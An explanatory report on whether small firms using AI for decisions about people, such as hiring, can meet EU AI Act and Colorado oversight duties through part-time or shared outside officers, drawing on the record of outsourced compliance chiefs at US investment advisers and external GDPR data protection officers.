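# Can small firms that use AI meet their safety obligations through shared outside expertise?

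## What small AI deployers must do, and the outside help on sale

A firm that uses an artificial intelligence system to make decisions about people has legal duties separate from those of the company that built the system. Someone at the firm must understand the tool, monitor it, step in when it goes wrong and explain its part in a decision to the person affected. Large companies hire staff for this, but a firm of thirty people generally cannot. Outside providers now offer small firms part-time officers, compliance services shared by several firms, audits and certificates. It is unclear whether this help provides oversight or mostly produces paperwork. There is little direct evidence from AI, but financial advice, data protection and workplace safety have used the same arrangements for years and have a much fuller record.

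When a recruitment firm with 30 employees buys a tool to rank job applicants, the company that built the tool is the provider and the recruitment firm is the deployer. The EU definitions, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), depend on what each company does, not on its size. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The recruitment firm wrote no code and cannot alter the model, but its recruiters decide when to use the ranking and what to do with it.

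### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest demands on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists tools that filter or evaluate job candidates among them. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the official text on deployers' duties. A recruitment firm that uses such a tool must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If it controls the input data, such as job descriptions, it must ensure that the data are relevant and representative enough for the tool's purpose. It must also keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them.

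The duty to monitor the tool has the most serious consequences. If the firm has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay, and it must stop using the tool. It must also report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and damage to property. A ranking tool that marks down older women could therefore cause a serious incident without visibly malfunctioning, and someone would have to check the pattern of rankings to notice.

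Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance-pricing tools, but not an ordinary recruitment firm. The recruitment firm will often still need a data protection impact assessment under the EU's general privacy law, and Article 26 requires it to use the provider's documentation for that assessment.

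None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its start date stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The provider decides when to redesign, so the recruitment firm could buy its tool in 2026, have no duties under Article 26 at the end of 2027, and become subject to all of them in 2028 after a major update.

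One duty, on AI literacy, applies now. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since the Omnibus, they only have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty also covers other people who work with AI systems on the firm's behalf, so it includes a contractor who reviews rankings as well as the firm's own recruiters.

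The Omnibus contains reliefs for small firms, but most help only firms that build AI. Small providers of high-risk systems can use a simplified form for their technical documentation and a simpler quality management system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists these among the measures that the Omnibus extends, in whole or part, to a new class of "small mid-cap" companies with fewer than 750 employees. The list also includes priority access to regulators' test environments and lower caps on fines. Of these measures, only the cap on fines is of much use to the recruitment firm, and only after something has gone wrong. For deployers, the Commission must publish practical examples on literacy, and guidelines on Article 26 that pay particular attention to small firms. But the Omnibus doesn't change the text of Article 26, which has no lighter version for a firm of thirty people.

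A small firm can also become a provider by accident. Under Article 25, it becomes one if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. A recruiter who sets up a general chatbot to score CVs may be doing the last of these. The original vendor normally has to help the new provider with documentation and technical access. Under the amended text, it does not have to if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. An hour of advice that alerts a small firm before it becomes a provider is probably the most valuable hour it could buy.

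### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments, but exempted firms with fewer than 50 full-time employees from some of that work. The state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with Senate Bill 26-189, which covers decisions from 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay that date. The new law replaces the duty of care, the risk programme and the impact assessment with a notice before use, a disclosure after an adverse outcome and a limited set of consumer rights, according to the employment-law firm Ogletree Deakins.

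The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the recruitment firm to tell applicants that it uses the tool, which it can do with a prominent public notice. When the tool materially influences a rejection, the firm has thirty days to give the applicant a plain-language explanation of the decision and the tool's role in it. The explanation must include instructions for finding out the tool's name, version and developer, and the sources of the personal data. The applicant may then correct wrong data and ask for a person to review the decision. The firm must keep its records for three years.

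Under the statute, this "meaningful human review" must be done by someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence (here the CV and the interview notes), have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, limits and main factors, and not default to the tool's output. The firm owes such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", the one phrase in the act that a small firm might rely on to reduce its obligations.

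The enrolled bill for Colorado's new act, the final text that goes to the governor, contains no headcount threshold or small-business exemption of any kind. It defines a deployer as a person doing business in Colorado that deploys a covered tool, and its exemptions are for sectors such as insurance and health care. The 2024 act exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees from some duties, and commentary in mid-2026 left it unclear whether that exemption had survived. Tech Jack Solutions, relaying law-firm analysis, reported that the new act modified it, and advised compliance teams to check the enrolled bill. Losing the exemption matters less than it might seem, because the new act drops the heaviest duties it covered, the risk programme and the impact assessment, for all firms. But a 30-person recruiter with Colorado applicants must provide the same notices and reviews as a national employer.

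### Four jobs for an outsider

Sellers of outside help tend to blur the differences between four jobs. An adviser tells the firm what the law requires and leaves the decisions to its managers. A fractional officer holds a named governance role at the firm, such as head of AI governance, part-time and usually for several firms at once, and rules on problems that staff raise. Internal auditors, who may be employees or a hired company, check the firm's own controls on behalf of its board. External auditors or certifiers give an opinion for outsiders such as customers, investors or regulators to rely on. Several firms may also pay jointly for a shared compliance function, a single staff or service that can supply each of them with an officer or an adviser.

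Combining these jobs creates conflicts of interest. A consultant who designed the recruitment firm's monitoring is poorly placed to audit it, and an officer who approved the ranking tool should not certify it to the firm's clients. The jobs also protect different people. A certificate may reassure an employer choosing between recruitment agencies, but it does little for an applicant whom the tool ranks last.

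Fractional AI officers follow the model of the part-time finance and security chiefs who already serve small companies. They usually charge a monthly retainer for a set number of hours or days, in which they list the firm's AI tools, write a policy, train staff, review new purchases and take calls when something goes wrong. No regulator licenses the title and most contracts are private, so going rates are hard to establish. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer charges $250 an hour and the recruitment firm buys two eight-hour days a month. The firm pays $48,000 a year, probably less than half the cost of a full-time specialist, and gets 16 hours a month. An officer with ten such clients has sold 160 hours, a full working month, before counting time for travel, study or finding new clients. If three clients have trouble in the same week, the officer has to take hours from the other seven.

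Material published by compliance businesses and guide-writers gives some idea of what buyers get. The website Agent Liability EU reduces the deployer's job to a minimum file: a risk record, an oversight register, a map of the instructions for use, a logging schedule and an incident protocol. These are sensible documents, but an outsider could write all of them without ever watching a recruiter use the tool. Accuracy is also uneven. *Colorado’s AI Act was repealed and replaced by SB 26-189* (Braidwood, 2026), written by the chief executive of the vendor GLACIS, gives 12 August 2026 as the act's "technical effective date", but the enrolled bill has no such date. A few provisions, mostly on rule-making, took effect on passage, and the rest follow on 1 January 2027. The error is harmless because Braidwood has the January compliance date right, but a thirty-person firm buys help because it cannot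 catch such mistakes itself.

Neither law creates the post of AI officer, so an outside AI officer has only the powers given in the contract. EU privacy law, by contrast, recognises external data protection officers and protects their independence.

### Handing over the work

As written, the laws let the recruitment firm outsource much of the work. Article 26 preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it arranges human oversight. Colorado's statute has the deployer designate an individual as reviewer and does not require that person to be an employee. On a natural reading, an outsider with enough authority could fill either role. But somebody still has to perform part of each duty inside the firm, day to day.

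| Duty | What an outsider can do | What the firm still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Following the provider's instructions | Turn them into a working procedure | Keep to the procedure on every vacancy |
| Human oversight and review | Train reviewers, or review contested rejections | Give the reviewer real power to overrule a recruiter |
| Monitoring and incidents | Analyse rankings and draft reports | Notice trouble between visits and stop using the tool |
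| Logs and records | Set retention periods and check samples | Hold the data and control the vendor account |
| Notices and explanations | Write the templates | Send the right one on time |
| AI literacy | Run the training | Release staff to attend it |

Legal responsibility stays with the deployer. In Colorado, a deployer may be liable for discrimination in a decision that the tool influenced, and courts divide the fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. The act voids any contract clause that indemnifies either of them for its own discrimination. That ban covers contracts for the use of the tool and contracts between developer and deployer, but it does not clearly cover a contract with an outside officer, and the act does not restrict insurance. The firm might therefore recover some money from a careless adviser, though the attorney general would still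 pursue the firm.

### Five tests of real oversight

A firm can lawfully outsource the work and still end up without meaningful oversight. Five tests distinguish real oversight from nominal oversight: whether the outsider has enough knowledge, time, authority, and independence, and whether anyone checks the outsider's work. These tests apply equally to an investment adviser's compliance chief and an AI officer.

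Knowledge covers the firm as well as the law. A specialist who knows the AI Act but has never watched the firm's recruiters work may not realise that they open only the top ten names, so anyone ranked lower is in effect rejected. Time means enough hours, available when the firm needs them, which a fixed monthly visit does not guarantee.

Authority means access to records and people, and the power to halt operations. At a firm of thirty people, whether the officer has it usually depends on the founder. The officer has authority if the founder will let them shut off the tool even in a week when the largest client wants a shortlist by Friday.

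Outside experts can find it hard to stay independent. They have no boss at the firm and no career there to protect, which is a fair argument for hiring them. But the client pays them and can end the contract, often at a month's notice. As a result, their judgment may start to favour the client's interests, a problem called consultant capture. An officer who recommended the ranking tool has a further reason to find nothing wrong with it.

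The remaining test is whether anyone other than the client examines the outsider's work. Regulators are the obvious candidates, but they are also the most tempted by regulatory reliance, which means accepting an outsider's work in place of their own checks or as a reason to do fewer of them. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. The act gives that office $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it will need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, says the office has indicated that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Until 2030, a firm also generally gets sixty days to fix a curable violation before the state can sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.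 The state is therefore unlikely to check what a small recruiter's part-time officer did.

The two laws require only some of this. The European law requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. Colorado's also requires that they have information and not simply follow the AI's output. Neither statute sets a minimum number of hours or requires the overseer to be independent of the firm's commercial interests. Colorado's implementing rules may go further. Ogletree Deakins read the August 2026 draft as reinforcing the independence of the review process and the reviewer's authority to override adverse outcomes.

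### Tools that change and tools that nobody at the firm can see into

AI tools often change after the customer has bought them. A vendor may retrain the ranking model or alter a default setting, and the next day the tool lists candidates in a different order. Colorado's act requires the developer to notify deployers of a "material update" "within a reasonable time". Such updates include changes to model parameters, default settings and documentation that are likely to affect the tool's outputs. Public release notes are enough if the developer also tells each deployer directly that they exist. The act does not require notice before the change goes live, so an officer who tested the tool in January may, at the March visit, be vouching for a version the vendor has since changed.

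If eight of a shared officer's clients use the same tool, one update creates eight jobs on the same day for someone with limited hours. But the officer can study the update once and give the findings to all eight, which no single in-house employee could do. The findings won't fully apply to every firm, because each uses the ranking in its own way.

The deployer also tends to know little about how the tool works. Ogletree Deakins observed that employers rely on what developers tell them when choosing which tools to buy. Colorado's act lets a developer protect its trade secrets, though it must tell the deployer when it withholds information needed for the act's disclosures. A reviewer is entitled to understand the principal factors behind an output but has no right to the source code or the model weights. The state's October 2026 draft rules would expect deployers to know more. As Crenshaw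 describes them, they would make a deployer name the sources of the personal data and would presume that it knows the sources its vendor used. Crenshaw calls this infeasible for firms with complicated supply chains. The Chamber routinely argues for lighter rules, but the statute partly supports it on this point, since the act ties the disclosure to what the developer has actually supplied.

Hiring an outside expert does not let a firm see how the vendor's tool works internally. The expert works under the same vendor contract as the firm and sees the same instructions and outputs. But the expert can test the tool from the outside, by submitting pairs of CVs that differ in one detail and comparing their ranks, or by comparing how often the tool shortlists people from different groups. New York City's hiring-tool law requires outside bias audits based on comparisons between groups.

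A small firm quickly runs short of data when it checks a hiring tool for bias. Suppose a fair tool shortlists a quarter of all applicants, and 20 of the firm's applicants belong to one ethnic group. The firm would expect five of them to be shortlisted, but chance alone will produce two or fewer about 9% of the time, so even a result that low is weak evidence of bias. If ten such firms pooled their records, they would have 200 applicants from that group, and a fair tool would practically never shortlist as few as 20 of them. A shared service could make that comparison, which an officer at a single firm could not, provided that all ten firms used the same version of the tool.

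## Outsourced compliance chiefs at US investment advisers

Small US investment advisers have been hiring outside compliance chiefs for about twenty years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, adopted a compliance rule for all its registered advisers in December 2003. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the rule requires an adviser to adopt policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, name one individual as chief compliance officer to administer them, and review them at least once a year. The officer does not have to be an employee.

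The SEC said in 2003 that an adviser's compliance chief should know the securities laws, have the authority to develop and enforce policies, and work actively to understand the firm's particular risks. It also listed ten areas that a compliance programme should cover where relevant, including trading, marketing, the safekeeping of client assets and the accuracy of what the firm tells regulators.

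According to the Investment Adviser Association's *Industry Statistics*, advisers who mainly serve individuals have eight employees on average, so a full-time compliance chief would make up an eighth of the staff at a firm of that size. Victoria Olson DeLucia of the consultancy Confluence has worked as an outside compliance officer since 2014. She told the trade magazine Financial Planning that firms outsource the role because they have realised how much expertise it takes and lack the budget for a full-time person (*More RIAs are outsourcing their compliance. Is that a problem?*; an RIA is a registered investment adviser).

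Firms that keep the job in-house often give it to someone who runs the firm. The Investment Adviser Association and COMPLY's *Investment Adviser Industry Snapshot 2025* (2025) analyses the other titles that compliance chiefs hold, in a group covering about four-fifths of SEC-registered advisers. At roughly one in five of these firms, the compliance chief is also the president, the chief executive or another leader of the firm, and at about a tenth it is the managing member or partner. These people know the business and have the authority to stop any activity, but an outsider may still be an improvement, even with limited hours, because leaders who hold the compliance job are checking their own conduct.

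### What examiners found in 2015

In 2015 the SEC's examinations office carried out nearly 20 examinations of advisers and funds that had outsourced the role of compliance chief. It published the results that November in a risk alert, a notice to firms about what its examiners have been finding. Examiners interviewed the compliance chiefs and senior employees. According to Morgan Lewis, they looked at whether the officer had enough authority and resources to enforce the firm's policies, and whether the programme could prevent, detect and fix violations. They also considered how openly people communicated, and whether compliance work was proactive or only reactive.

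Where the officer regularly met the firm's people face to face, examiners tended to see stronger working relationships, officers who knew more about the business, and better compliance. According to the law firm Venable's *Fund Forum* (2016), examiners also seemed satisfied when the officer had enough resources for the work and the power to obtain records independently for the annual review.

An outside compliance officer's power to obtain records matters because some firms chose which records the officer saw. *Compliance Outsourcing By Investment Advisors Drawing Fire From SEC* (Financial Advisor, 2015) reported that examiners faulted advisers and funds for this because it could undermine the annual review. The officer's report could describe the selected records accurately even if they were not representative of the firm's files.

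Officers who relied on generic paperwork tended to get poor results. Some used standard checklists that did not capture the firm's business model or risks, and some compliance manuals built from the officer's templates contained policies for activities the firm did not carry on. Officers who knew little about a firm's practices also failed to notice when its questionnaire answers did not match what it did. Most seriously, some officers interviewed by examiners "could not articulate the business or compliance risks of the registrant", according to an examiners' passage quoted in WatersTechnology's *Outsourced CCOs, Back Under the Microscope*. In some cases the officer and the firm's principals described different risks.

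Examiners also worried about officers with many clients, particularly clients in different lines of business and far apart. Distance and workload both reduce visits, and fewer visits seem to have reduced officers' authority as well as their knowledge. Officers who rarely came to the office had little visibility and limited authority there, according to COMPLY's *SEC Issues Risk Alert on Outsourcing the Chief Compliance Officer Role* (2015). COMPLY sells compliance services, but its account is consistent with the other accounts.

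Law firms interpreted the same alert differently. Morgan Lewis thought outsourcing was of substantial concern to SEC staff. Morrison & Foerster's *OCIE Cautions Advisers About Outsourcing Compliance Activities* reported that examiners had found outsourced programmes generally effective, with some room for improvement. Both readings are possible because the published findings refer to "certain" officers and "some instances" without counting them. Even a count would reveal little about how common the faults were, because the SEC examined so few firms and did not choose them at random. If four of 20 randomly chosen firms had shown a fault, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 6% and 44%.

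The review also had no comparison group of firms with in-house officers, which is a serious gap because in-house officers have many of the same problems. Proskauer's *OCIE Risk Alert on Common Deficiencies Observed in Adviser Compliance Programs* describes a 2020 SEC alert on advisers in general. Examiners found that some compliance chiefs had too many other duties to give compliance enough time, and that some lacked authority within their firms. The 2015 findings do not show that visits cause good compliance, either. A founder who welcomes a monthly visit from the compliance chief probably took the rules seriously already.

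### The $182 million filing

The SEC documented one failure in much more detail. David Osunkwo, a lawyer, was a principal of Strategic Consulting Advisors, an Illinois firm that supplied compliance chiefs to investment managers. In 2010 and 2011 he served as compliance chief at two advisers under common ownership, Aegis Capital and Circle One Wealth Management. His duties included preparing and filing Form ADV, the annual report in which an adviser states, among other things, how much client money it manages.

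In early 2011 the owners were merging the two advisers and wanted a single form for both. The SEC's *Order Making Findings, and Imposing Remedial Sanctions and a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2017) reproduces the email in which the chief investment officer gave Osunkwo the figures. He believed there was $36.8 million in funds and $96.1 million in accounts at the brokers Schwab and Fidelity. For Circle One he wrote "probably higher than $50m", and he hoped a colleague had given Osunkwo a number that day. He put the total in the "$182.89m range". The three figures add up to that only if Circle One is counted as exactly $50 million.

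Osunkwo filed the form on 4 April 2011, reporting a guess of $182 million under management and 1,289 accounts. The two firms actually managed $62.9 million between them, and the form overstated the number of accounts by at least 1,000. With the deadline close, Osunkwo had also listed the chief investment officer as the person certifying the form, without confirming this with him.

Osunkwo settled in August 2017 without admitting or denying the findings. He agreed to a $30,000 penalty and a 12-month suspension from the securities industry. The SEC found that he had "willfully" made an untrue statement, which in securities law means only that he knew what he was doing, not that he knew he was breaking a rule. It criticised him and his firm for not taking sufficient steps to check the numbers. That November, the SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative Proceedings and Imposing Temporary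 Suspension* (2017) also suspended him from practising before the agency as a lawyer. The suspension would become permanent unless he petitioned within thirty days.

Hiring an outside compliance chief did not protect the two client firms. In *Initial Decision of Default*, Grimes (2016), an SEC administrative law judge, ruled that both had violated the law themselves by misreporting their assets and failing to keep required books and records. Neither had answered the charges, so he took the allegations as true. The SEC's *Order Dismissing Proceedings* (2018) records that the agency barred the firms' chief operating officer from the industry. The agency dropped its case against the consultancy, Strategic Consulting Advisors, because it was defunct and had no assets. Clients therefore could not have recovered their losses from it.

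### Was he entitled to rely on management?

Osunkwo had a serious defence, but no hearing tested it. He argued in *Respondent David I. Osunkwo's Pre-Hearing Brief* in July 2016, a year before the settlement, that senior managers are responsible for a firm's filings and that a compliance chief may rely on what they supply. He wrote that he was not an auditor and could not be expected to verify every assumption underlying the business. The chief investment officer, to whom he reported, had promised to help complete the form "quickly and accurately", and had received a copy that week without objecting to the figures or to his own name on it.

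Osunkwo also argued that nothing had looked wrong. A year earlier Aegis had reported almost $165 million, and he had seen a spreadsheet at the time listing each client, account and custodian, so $182 million for the merged business was not surprising. The SEC's 2009 examination of Aegis had found many deficiencies but had not questioned how the firm counted its assets. But Grimes accepted that Aegis had grossly overstated the earlier total too, so Osunkwo had compared the new figure with another false one.

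Osunkwo said the error came mostly from a misunderstanding about which accounts to count. Aegis had included accounts on which its staff earned only commissions or referral fees, with no agreement to manage the money. He learned this only after SEC examiners arrived in August 2011 and asked for support for the figures. He then had the firm give him hard copies of its management agreements, which confirmed the mistake.

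This weakens his claim that he could not have obtained a different number even by going to the operations staff directly. Reading some contracts would have been a better check. Suppose none of the 1,000 excess accounts had a management agreement, so that at most 289 of the 1,289 accounts were genuine. If he had asked for the agreements behind five accounts chosen at random, the chance that all five existed would have been less than one in a thousand. He also had a few days to do this, since the estimates came on 31 March and the firm did not file until 4 April because its account with the filing system was short of funds.

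Authority was the clearest failure among the five tests of real oversight. Osunkwo answered to the executive whose figures he was reporting. He also could not act alone on a second filing, the form to withdraw Aegis's registration. By his account, he prepared it and reminded managers about it for months, but they held it back on the advice of their litigation lawyers. The form was still unfiled when the owners ended his engagement in December 2011, and Aegis did not withdraw until March 2012.

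The outsourced compliance chief at Aegis knew the law well but did not know enough about the firm. In 2010 he correctly refused repeated requests to include the assets of a business that Aegis had not finished acquiring, which is the best evidence that he could be independent when a request was plainly improper. But after a year in the post, he did not know that Aegis was counting money it did not manage. He put the chief investment officer's estimate into the 2011 form, and his 2016 brief describes "insistent pressure" from that officer and the chief operating officer to get it filed. His consultancy depended on those managers for its contract, but the SEC did not find that he had compromised his judgment to keep a client.

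It is hard to say whether the outside officer had enough time, because the SEC's findings do not give his hours or his number of other clients. Two other consultants at his firm supported him. The remaining test was a check by someone else, and that check worked. A routine SEC examination found the overstatement within about six months of the filing. The SEC had not accepted the officer's work in place of its own.

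An in-house compliance chief might have done no better than Osunkwo. Before he arrived, the chief operating officer was acting compliance chief, and she testified that she had personally verified Aegis's assets against account statements. Those statements would show that the money existed, but not whether Aegis had a contract to manage it. The case is therefore stronger evidence about officers who report to the people they check than about outsourcing.

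### How many clients one officer can serve

The Investment Adviser Association and COMPLY found from Form ADV data that an unrelated third party employed or paid the compliance chief at 7.6% of SEC-registered advisers in 2024 (about 1,200 of 15,870 firms), up from 5.9% in 2021. Among advisers managing more than $5 billion, the share was 3.8%.

Financial Planning cites a larger number from the data company ISS Market Intelligence, which counts more than 2,500 people serving as compliance chief at two or more advisers. They cannot all be outsiders at SEC-registered firms, since they would fill at least 5,000 posts, more than four times the 1,200. Besides independent contractors, the larger count probably includes people who cover several sister companies under one owner, and perhaps officers at small advisers registered only with a state.

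Most of these compliance chiefs serve two or three firms. More than 60 serve five or more, and just over a dozen serve ten or more. Stacy Sizemore of the consultancy tru Independence told Financial Planning that she was compliance chief at 14 advisers instead of her usual six to eight, because she was filling in at several firms that were joining her company's service. Confluence, where DeLucia works, limits each of its officers to three firms.

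If a full-time officer works 1,800 hours a year and does nothing but client work, those limits translate into very different amounts of attention.

| Number of clients | Hours per client each year | Hours per client each week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 300 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 225 | 4.3 |
| 14 | 129 | 2.5 |

An officer with 14 clients can give each firm less than 11 hours a month, compared with 16 for the part-time AI officer imagined earlier. Visiting every firm for one day a month would take 168 of the officer's 225 eight-hour working days. Quarterly visits would take 56 days, which is manageable, but the officer would miss much of what happens between them.

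Nearly all of an outsourced officer's clients also face the same deadline at the end of March, because more than 95% of advisers end their financial year in December and must update Form ADV within 90 days. An officer with 14 clients has about 32 hours for each of them in the first quarter, for the annual form and everything else. Osunkwo received his estimates on deadline day, and an officer with a dozen similar emails would have even less chance to question one of them.

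These figures overstate the problem where the named officer has a team. Financial Planning describes businesses in which one person's name appears on dozens of filings while a larger staff does much of the work. A team adds hours and can cover absences, but the named officer may never have met the people at the firm, in which case it is other team members who know the firm. Nobody has published data on how many hours outside officers or their teams spend on each client, or on how results change with the number of clients. An eight-person adviser with one simple strategy might do well on 129 hours a year, while a firm going through a merger needs more.

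### Clean public records

Financial Planning reports that relatively few advisers served by officers with many clients have public disclosures tied to compliance failures. This is weak evidence that heavy sharing works, because most small firms would have clean records whoever ran their compliance. In 2024, 87.6% of all SEC-registered advisers reported no disciplinary history, and smaller firms are less likely than large ones to report any. If a dozen officers served ten firms each, about 15 of the 120 firms would have a record at the industry average rate, and fewer at the rate for small firms. That is too few to reveal a modest difference between good and bad oversight.

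Most compliance faults never become public. When examiners find problems, they usually send the firm a private deficiency letter listing what it must correct. DeLucia told Financial Planning that a letter can contain anything from one finding to "a boatload", and that the SEC then raises its estimate of the firm's risk and returns sooner. Clients and competitors don't see the letter or the risk estimate.

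Aegis shows that a firm can have compliance problems despite a clean record. According to Osunkwo, the firm received a deficiency letter in July 2009, and the SEC opened a formal investigation. The SEC closed the investigation without action on 29 March 2011, six days before Osunkwo filed the false form.

Other firms have clean records because the SEC has never examined them. Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC's 2026 Examination Priorities for Investment Advisers* notes that the agency still prioritizes such advisers. The SEC could test the claim properly, since it holds both the deficiency letters and the forms that identify outside officers. It could compare examined firms of similar size and business by whether the officer was an employee, an outsider with a few clients or an outsider with many. It has not published such a comparison.

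### The disclosure question and the abandoned rule

The SEC can identify outside officers through Item 1.J(2) of its *Form ADV Part 1A*. An adviser whose compliance chief works for or is paid by an unrelated party must name that party and give its employer identification number, if it has one. The SEC proposed this question in May 2015, a few months before the risk alert. It adopted the question in August 2016, and advisers had to answer it from October 2017, according to the broker Schwab. The question does not cover how many other clients the officer has or how many hours the adviser has bought.

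DeLucia says the answers are no longer publicly visible, and she thinks this may mean the SEC now cares less about who employs the officer than about results. The SEC has not confirmed her account. It was still collecting the answers in the filings behind the 2024 figures. If the answers are now hidden, investors have lost a simple way to learn that their adviser's compliance chief is an outsider.

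The SEC proposed broader rules on outsourcing by investment advisers in October 2022 and formally withdrew them on 12 June 2025 (Ropes & Gray, *SEC Clears Unfinished Rulemakings from Regulatory Agenda*, 2025). They were among 14 proposals it dropped that day (Dechert, *SEC Withdraws Significant Number of Rule Proposals*, 2025). The SEC said it did not intend to issue final versions and would start again with a new proposal if it returned to any of the subjects, according to *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* by the law firm Vedder Price.

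The 2003 rule still applies when an adviser outsources the role of chief compliance officer, and the adviser remains responsible for its own compliance. No federal rule limits how many firms one officer may serve, so an adviser that wants a limit has to write it into the contract. DeLucia advises firms to ask a prospective officer how many other clients they have and what their maximum is.

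## External data protection officers in Europe

European privacy law gives outside data protection officers protections that compliance chiefs at US investment advisers have to negotiate for themselves. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. It expressly allows them to hire a contractor for the job and forbids them to interfere with that person's work. More than 700,000 organisations had registered an officer by 2023, according to research cited in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national privacy regulators coordinate their work.

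### The officer's legal position

Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and a company that handles data on its behalf is a processor. When a 30-person recruitment firm uses a vendor's hosted tool to rank CVs, the firm is normally the controller and the vendor is its processor.

Article 37 requires controllers and processors to appoint an officer if they are public bodies, if their core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or if those activities involve large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records. The article has no headcount threshold, so whether the recruitment firm needs an officer depends on what counts as "large scale". Member states can require officers in more cases. Germany required one at any firm where at least ten people regularly processed personal data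 by computer, and raised that number to 20 in 2019.

A group of companies may appoint a single officer if every establishment can easily reach that person, and public bodies may also share one. The article does not mention sharing between unrelated private firms, but a contractor can sign a separate service contract with each firm. The officer needs expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, whether employed or contracted.

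Under Article 38, the organisation must involve the officer in good time in every issue that concerns personal data, and provide the resources and access the job requires. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

Under Article 39 of the GDPR, the officer advises the organisation, monitors its compliance, advises on impact assessments when asked, and deals with the regulator. None of these tasks gives the officer a veto, so the officer can warn top management about a ranking tool, but only management can switch it off. An outside officer told staff in March 2025, "We do not approve anything", according to minutes (in Danish) from Aabenraa Kommune (2025), a municipality in southern Denmark.

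As published, two recent European Commission proposals to lighten the GDPR would not amend Articles 37 to 39, which cover data protection officers. In May 2025 the Commission proposed to excuse more firms with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of their data processing. In November 2025 it proposed looser rules on reporting data breaches, alongside the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### When an officer has a conflict of interest

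Article 38 lets an officer perform other tasks if they cause no conflict of interest. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) explained this condition in February 2023 in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC*. The case concerned an employee who chaired the works council, the elected body that represents staff. In 2015 X-FAB, its parent and its German sister companies had each appointed him as data protection officer. They removed him in December 2017 at the request of the regional privacy authority, and he sued to keep the post.

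The court held that an officer cannot have tasks that would lead them to determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the officer has to review those choices independently. It left national courts to apply the test case by case, considering the organisation's structure and policies. In June of that year, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that chairing a works council is typically incompatible with the role.

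A consultant might sell the recruitment firm its ranking tool and then become the firm's data protection officer. If the consultant also decided which applicant data the tool would use and how long to keep them, the consultant has determined the methods of processing and should not review them. If the firm made those choices itself, it is less clear whether the consultant may review them. The court's narrower wording concerns tasks that the organisation gives the officer, and selling a product is not obviously one of those. But the judgment also excludes any task that "could impair" the officer's work, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that defending one's own product does so.

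The test covers what an officer does for the client, so it does not cover a contractor's ordinary dependence on a monthly fee. The ban on dismissal helps a little, because the CJEU confirmed that it protects contractors as well as employees, though not officers who are unqualified or have a conflict of interest. However, a client that dislikes its officer's advice could let a one-year contract expire without giving a reason, and the officer would struggle to prove that the advice was the cause.

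Regulators have also found conflicts specific to outside officers. The EDPB describes law firms that serve as a client's officer and also represent that client in court in data protection cases. One regulator found the same outside officer working for both a controller and its processor, although the controller is supposed to monitor the processor. Another found a contract that treated the officer as a data processor. A processor works on the controller's instructions, which an officer may not do. JD Supra reported that the EDPB also considers the role incompatible with acting as the EU representative of a firm based elsewhere.

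### Fines

Organisations that break Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR risk fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The best-known penalties for conflicts of interest all concern in-house data protection officers.

In April 2020 the Belgian regulator fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer, an employee, also headed its compliance, risk management and audit departments. He was therefore responsible for data processing that he was supposed to check. Many small firms would probably consider their head of compliance the natural choice.

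The Berlin regulator imposed a much larger fine of €525,000 on an e-commerce company in September 2022. The company had appointed a data protection officer to monitor decisions that he had made himself in another role, according to the Berlin DPA's *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (2022). According to the fines database Enforcement Tracker, he was also managing director of two service companies that processed the firm's data. Those companies belonged to the same group as the firm, so he was a group insider rather than an independent contractor.

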